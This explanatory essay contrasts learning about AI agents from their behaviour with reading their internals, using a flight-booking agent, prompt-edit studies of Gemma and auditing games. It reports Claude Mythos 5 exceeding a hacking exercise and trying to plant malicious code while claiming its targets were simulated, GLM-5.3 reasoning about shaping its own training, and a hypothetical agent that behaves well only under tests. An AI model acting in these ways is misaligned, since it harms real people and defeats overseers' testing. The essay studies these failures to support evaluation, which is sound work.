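| | Price | Arrival time | Risk of missing the connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | −14 | 60 | −6 | 40 |
| Flight with a layover | −9 | 55 | −16 | 30 |

The totals show only that the agent prefers the direct flight by 10 points. A viewer can see from the parts that it gives up 5 points on price, gains 5 on arrival time and avoids 10 points of risk.

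One group saw these values as bars. Another saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group with both explanations described how the agent worked significantly better than the group with none, and its members found the task disproportionately demanding. Despite their better descriptions, they predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group did at some decisions.

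### Explaining a mistake without looking inside

Language models have no short formula to display. In the most thorough recent comparison, Karvonen and colleagues explained their behaviour from the outside and then tested whether tools that read activations could improve on that. They built an automated system that works in four steps:

1. *Sample.* Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each.
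2. *Screen.* Have another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* Let an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collect new responses each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. *Verify.* Have a separate judge check how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one of the prompts, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum, with the parameters "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than the first parameter, then adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 produce a number between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

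The other edits narrowed down the cause:

| Change to the prompt | Wrong about the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment that explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
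| Rename them "a" and "b" | 3% |

Gemma went wrong mainly when the two names together suggested the bottom and top of a range. Either name alone caused few mistakes, and the rest of the script made no difference. A programmer who knows this can predict the mistake in other functions and avoid it by choosing different names. She does not learn which weights or activations cause it, and Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

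Editing the prompt can also correct what a model writes about itself. A small model that reasoned before answering was asked to choose two shows from a list of fourteen for a story. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times, and it mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the investigating agent moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times in 30.

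The order of a list could easily affect a flight agent's recommendations too. To test this, the traveller could paste in a list of flights, ask for a recommendation without a booking, then reverse the list and ask again. She would need to repeat this several times to allow for random variation. A company could do it on a large scale, since a full investigation of one behaviour cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

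### Three ways of reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the edits to test whether internals add anything. The predictor, again a language model, read the original conversation and a claim such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. True claims came from edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had chosen to test each of those edits.

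In some runs the predictor saw only the conversation. In others it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of the activations at a chosen word.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks those activations down into features, each with a short label.

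The score is how often the predictor gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would get 0.5. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different predictors:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With the activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With the natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
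| With the sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3 8B, either. Allowing more requests made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool.

The tools' output did affect the predictors' verdicts. For example, when Opus used the natural-language autoencoder, it changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit won't matter". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

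In one of the failures, a user asked Gemma, which had access to tools, what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch. The user didn't name a channel, but Gemma looked up the goals of one called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Gemma had copied this default, and changing it stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor chose the wrong cause, although it had leaned towards the right one when it had read only the conversation.

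The tools sometimes helped. Gemma told a user that a piece of code was a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, when it was a by-product of the program that had reconstructed the code. From the conversation, the predictor guessed that the surrounding text had caused the mistake. The descriptions of Gemma's activations only repeated a phrase about optimisation and didn't mention that text, so the predictor revised its guess. The revision was right, because Gemma makes the same mistake when given the code without that text.

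Karvonen and colleagues think the tools usually failed because their output did not connect cause and effect. The output nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims they examined. Looser hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but the predictor could already infer nearly as much from the conversation.

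This leaves several possibilities open. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would need to trace the computation through the weights. Or activations may contain that information, but researchers may need better tools to extract it, or the predictors may need more help to use it.

Karvonen and colleagues used four published cases to check a common defence of these tools, that their real value is in suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. In one case, a model had ignored a wrong answer from a calculator tool and reported the right one, because it had already solved the problem itself. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without revealing the cause. The models' first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time in every case, and usually more often. Four cases are very few, but they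 suggest that an informed outsider could have come up with the same explanations.

The main experiment also has limits. The predictors were language models, and people might use the tools differently. The tools could read activations but not alter them, because altering them comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor has to guess. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score. The main results cover only two models, both much weaker than those behind current agents, and only mistakes that an edit to the prompt can explain. The tools might do better on behaviour without such a simple cause, though their answers would be harder to check.

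### Models trained to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the models' own explanations, with less favourable results than Mayne and colleagues. Explanations from untrained Qwen models didn't help any of five observers, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Opus 4.8. Mayne and colleagues mostly used tables of facts and a fixed choice of answers, whereas these explanations were about odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

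Training the models on the results of thousands of investigations made the explanations more specific and more confident. They helped the weaker observers but misled the stronger ones, because many of the specific claims were wrong.

A narrower kind of training worked better. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, rather than explain itself. After training on roughly 40,000 such questions each, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B both scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on new investigations, including on conversations from a source not used in training.

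The training also helped the models recognise when a hint in the prompt had changed their answer, a task it hadn't covered. Before training, Qwen3 8B almost always reported that the hint had changed its answer, whether or not it had. Afterwards, when the hint was the user's own opinion, it recognised 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and wrongly reported a change in 9% of the others. The larger model still rarely reported a change, and recognised only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer, up from none.

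A model might predict itself well because it has some access to its own workings. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical records of Qwen's behaviour, and then did the same with Llama's. In both cases the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model that had produced it, so an outsider with the same records could learn as much about each model as the model learned about itself. An earlier study had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower setting, so the question remains open.

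That is encouraging for behavioural legibility because it shows that a record of behaviour can be enough to learn how a model responds to changes in its situation. But the Qwen training used more than 20,000 investigations, while the traveller has seen only six bookings.

### Two agents with the same record

Records have a limit that a longer record doesn't necessarily remove. Suppose there are two flight agents:

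- Agent A books the cheapest flight that leaves after seven.
- Agent B does the same unless that flight costs more than $1,500. It then books with a partner airline of the company that built it, whatever the price.

The traveller has taken 40 trips with one of these agents, and no fare has gone above $900. Both rules predict every booking, so the bookings aren't evidence for one rule over the other. If she initially thought she was 20 times as likely to have A as B because A's rule is shorter, she still thinks so. She may predict her agent's bookings perfectly for years and then lose $600 on a flight to Sydney.

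If agent B instead favoured the partner at random on one trip in a hundred, a longer record would help. There is a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) that 40 trips would include no example, but 1,000 test bookings would almost certainly include several. A rule that applies only above $1,500, however, would not show up in a thousand tests of domestic trips, so someone would have to think of testing expensive flights.

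Now suppose that agent B favours the partner only when it has a real payment card. The developer tests it with dummy cards, so it passes every time. More of these tests would make the developer more confident that the agent is impartial, but no more likely to be right. To detect the favouritism, the developer would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use or examine records of real purchases.

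In ordinary software, an engineer could find such a rule by reading the code, where it would be a line beginning with "if". A language model's weights contain no such line, but observing behaviour may not be enough to find the rule either, even in principle. Kim and colleagues, who otherwise favour learning about models through conversation, accept that deceptive behaviour might be impossible to distinguish from honest behaviour by inputs and outputs alone. One of their proposals is to question a model while researchers alter its internals, much as surgeons talk to a patient who is awake during brain surgery. A model that was hiding something would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers could see.

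### Conduct that depends on being tested

Agent B is invented, but real models do reason about whether they are being tested, and what they say about an action doesn't always match what they do. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network that included access to the real internet. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious run, in which the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. The attempt did no real-world harm.

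The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The problems were particularly marked in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

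Someone who tried to predict such a model's behaviour by asking it would often have been wrong. When a person says that an action would hurt others, that is usually some reason to expect she won't do it, but here that inference failed. The model's written reasoning could also mislead. A reader who accepted the claim that the targets were simulated might have concluded that the model would behave properly towards real people, which the original incident contradicts.

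People usually worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly outside it. In this incident the model appears to have mistaken a real situation for a test, or at least to have said it was one, and behaved badly. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions that the situation may be simulated. A hacking exercise without safeguards is very different from booking a flight, and the incident can't show how often an ordinary agent would act like this.

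In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts they reviewed for the safety organisation Apollo Research, in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training. It did this unprompted, on tasks that didn't mention training. For instance, it might consider that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future. In the examples they found, the goals it was protecting seemed to be ones its developers would want, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until its training was over.

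They found no model doing that, and their findings came from reading the model's written reasoning, without tools for inspecting activations. But they examined models only after training had finished. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers should look for this kind of reasoning throughout training, when it matters most. Customers never see what happens during training.

Written reasoning can also be too tangled to interpret. OpenAI reports that after intensive training to improve one model's abilities, the model reasoned so elaborately about how it might be scored that researchers had trouble telling whether it thought it was in a safety test. A model may also recognise a test but misjudge what it rewards, for example by concluding that it should follow every instruction when the right behaviour is to refuse a dangerous one.

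### Why the same tools helped in audits

Tools that read activations seem suited to finding out whether a model suspects a test without saying so. They have also succeeded in auditing games, a related task in which researchers train a model to have a hidden aim or a secret and an auditor tries to discover it. All three kinds of tool that failed in the prediction experiment had helped auditors in such games.

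Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by where the relevant information comes from. Narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that are unrelated to the conversation. In one game, a model learned a secret word that it must never say. An auditor can check which concepts are active as the model begins its reply and look for one that appears nowhere in the conversation. If the conversation is about the weather and the concept "ship" keeps turning up, "ship" is a good guess.

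Most everyday behaviour leaves no such stray concept. Gemma made a mistake about randomNum because of the words "max" and "min", which were in plain view among several hundred others. An auditor would not be surprised to see both concepts active, and would still have to find out whether they caused the mistake.

Whether the tools could expose agent B therefore depends on how it came to favour the partner airline. If the company deliberately trained it to do so, the airline's name might show up in the activations on trips where the text doesn't mention it. If the agent favoured the partner because a booking site lists it first, the name would already be in the text, so changing the order of the list would be a better test. Success in the games also depends on how the researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model, so it may not carry over to an aim that arose by accident in ordinary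 training.

Developers already use tools that read a model's internals to investigate questions they can't answer any other way. In the published safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, they use them to look for signs that a model privately suspected it was being tested. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, nobody knows the right answer in these cases, and the developers are mostly cautious about how far to trust the tools. Internals are most needed when behaviour can't settle a question, but that is also when it is hardest to check whether a tool has read them correctly. The same kinds of tool have failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that they fail on questions without them.

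### Which question, and whose

For a user of the flight agent and the people responsible for it, the options look like this:

| Question | Most useful evidence | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| What will it book on a trip like my earlier ones? | Its past bookings | The traveller |
| Which detail of the request changed its choice? | Repeated runs with one detail changed | The company or a researcher, and the traveller on a small scale |
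| Does the model contain an aim that hasn't yet affected what it does? | Activations and weights, together with tests designed to trigger the aim | Specialists at the developer, or outside evaluators to whom it gives access |
| Which part of the network has to change to remove a fault? | Weights and activations | The model's developer |

The traveller mostly asks the question in the top row, and the agent's internals would seldom help her answer it. Even if she could inspect the network's billions of numbers, she would have no quicker way to get a prediction from them than running the agent. Evidence about hidden aims also matters to her, particularly if the agent can spend her money without asking, but she has to rely on someone else to gather it.

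What specialists find inside the model helps a user only once somebody restates it as behaviour. She can't act on the finding that a feature for the partner airline was active while the agent compared fares, but she can follow the warning "above $1,500, check the other airlines yourself" and test it the next time she flies to Sydney.
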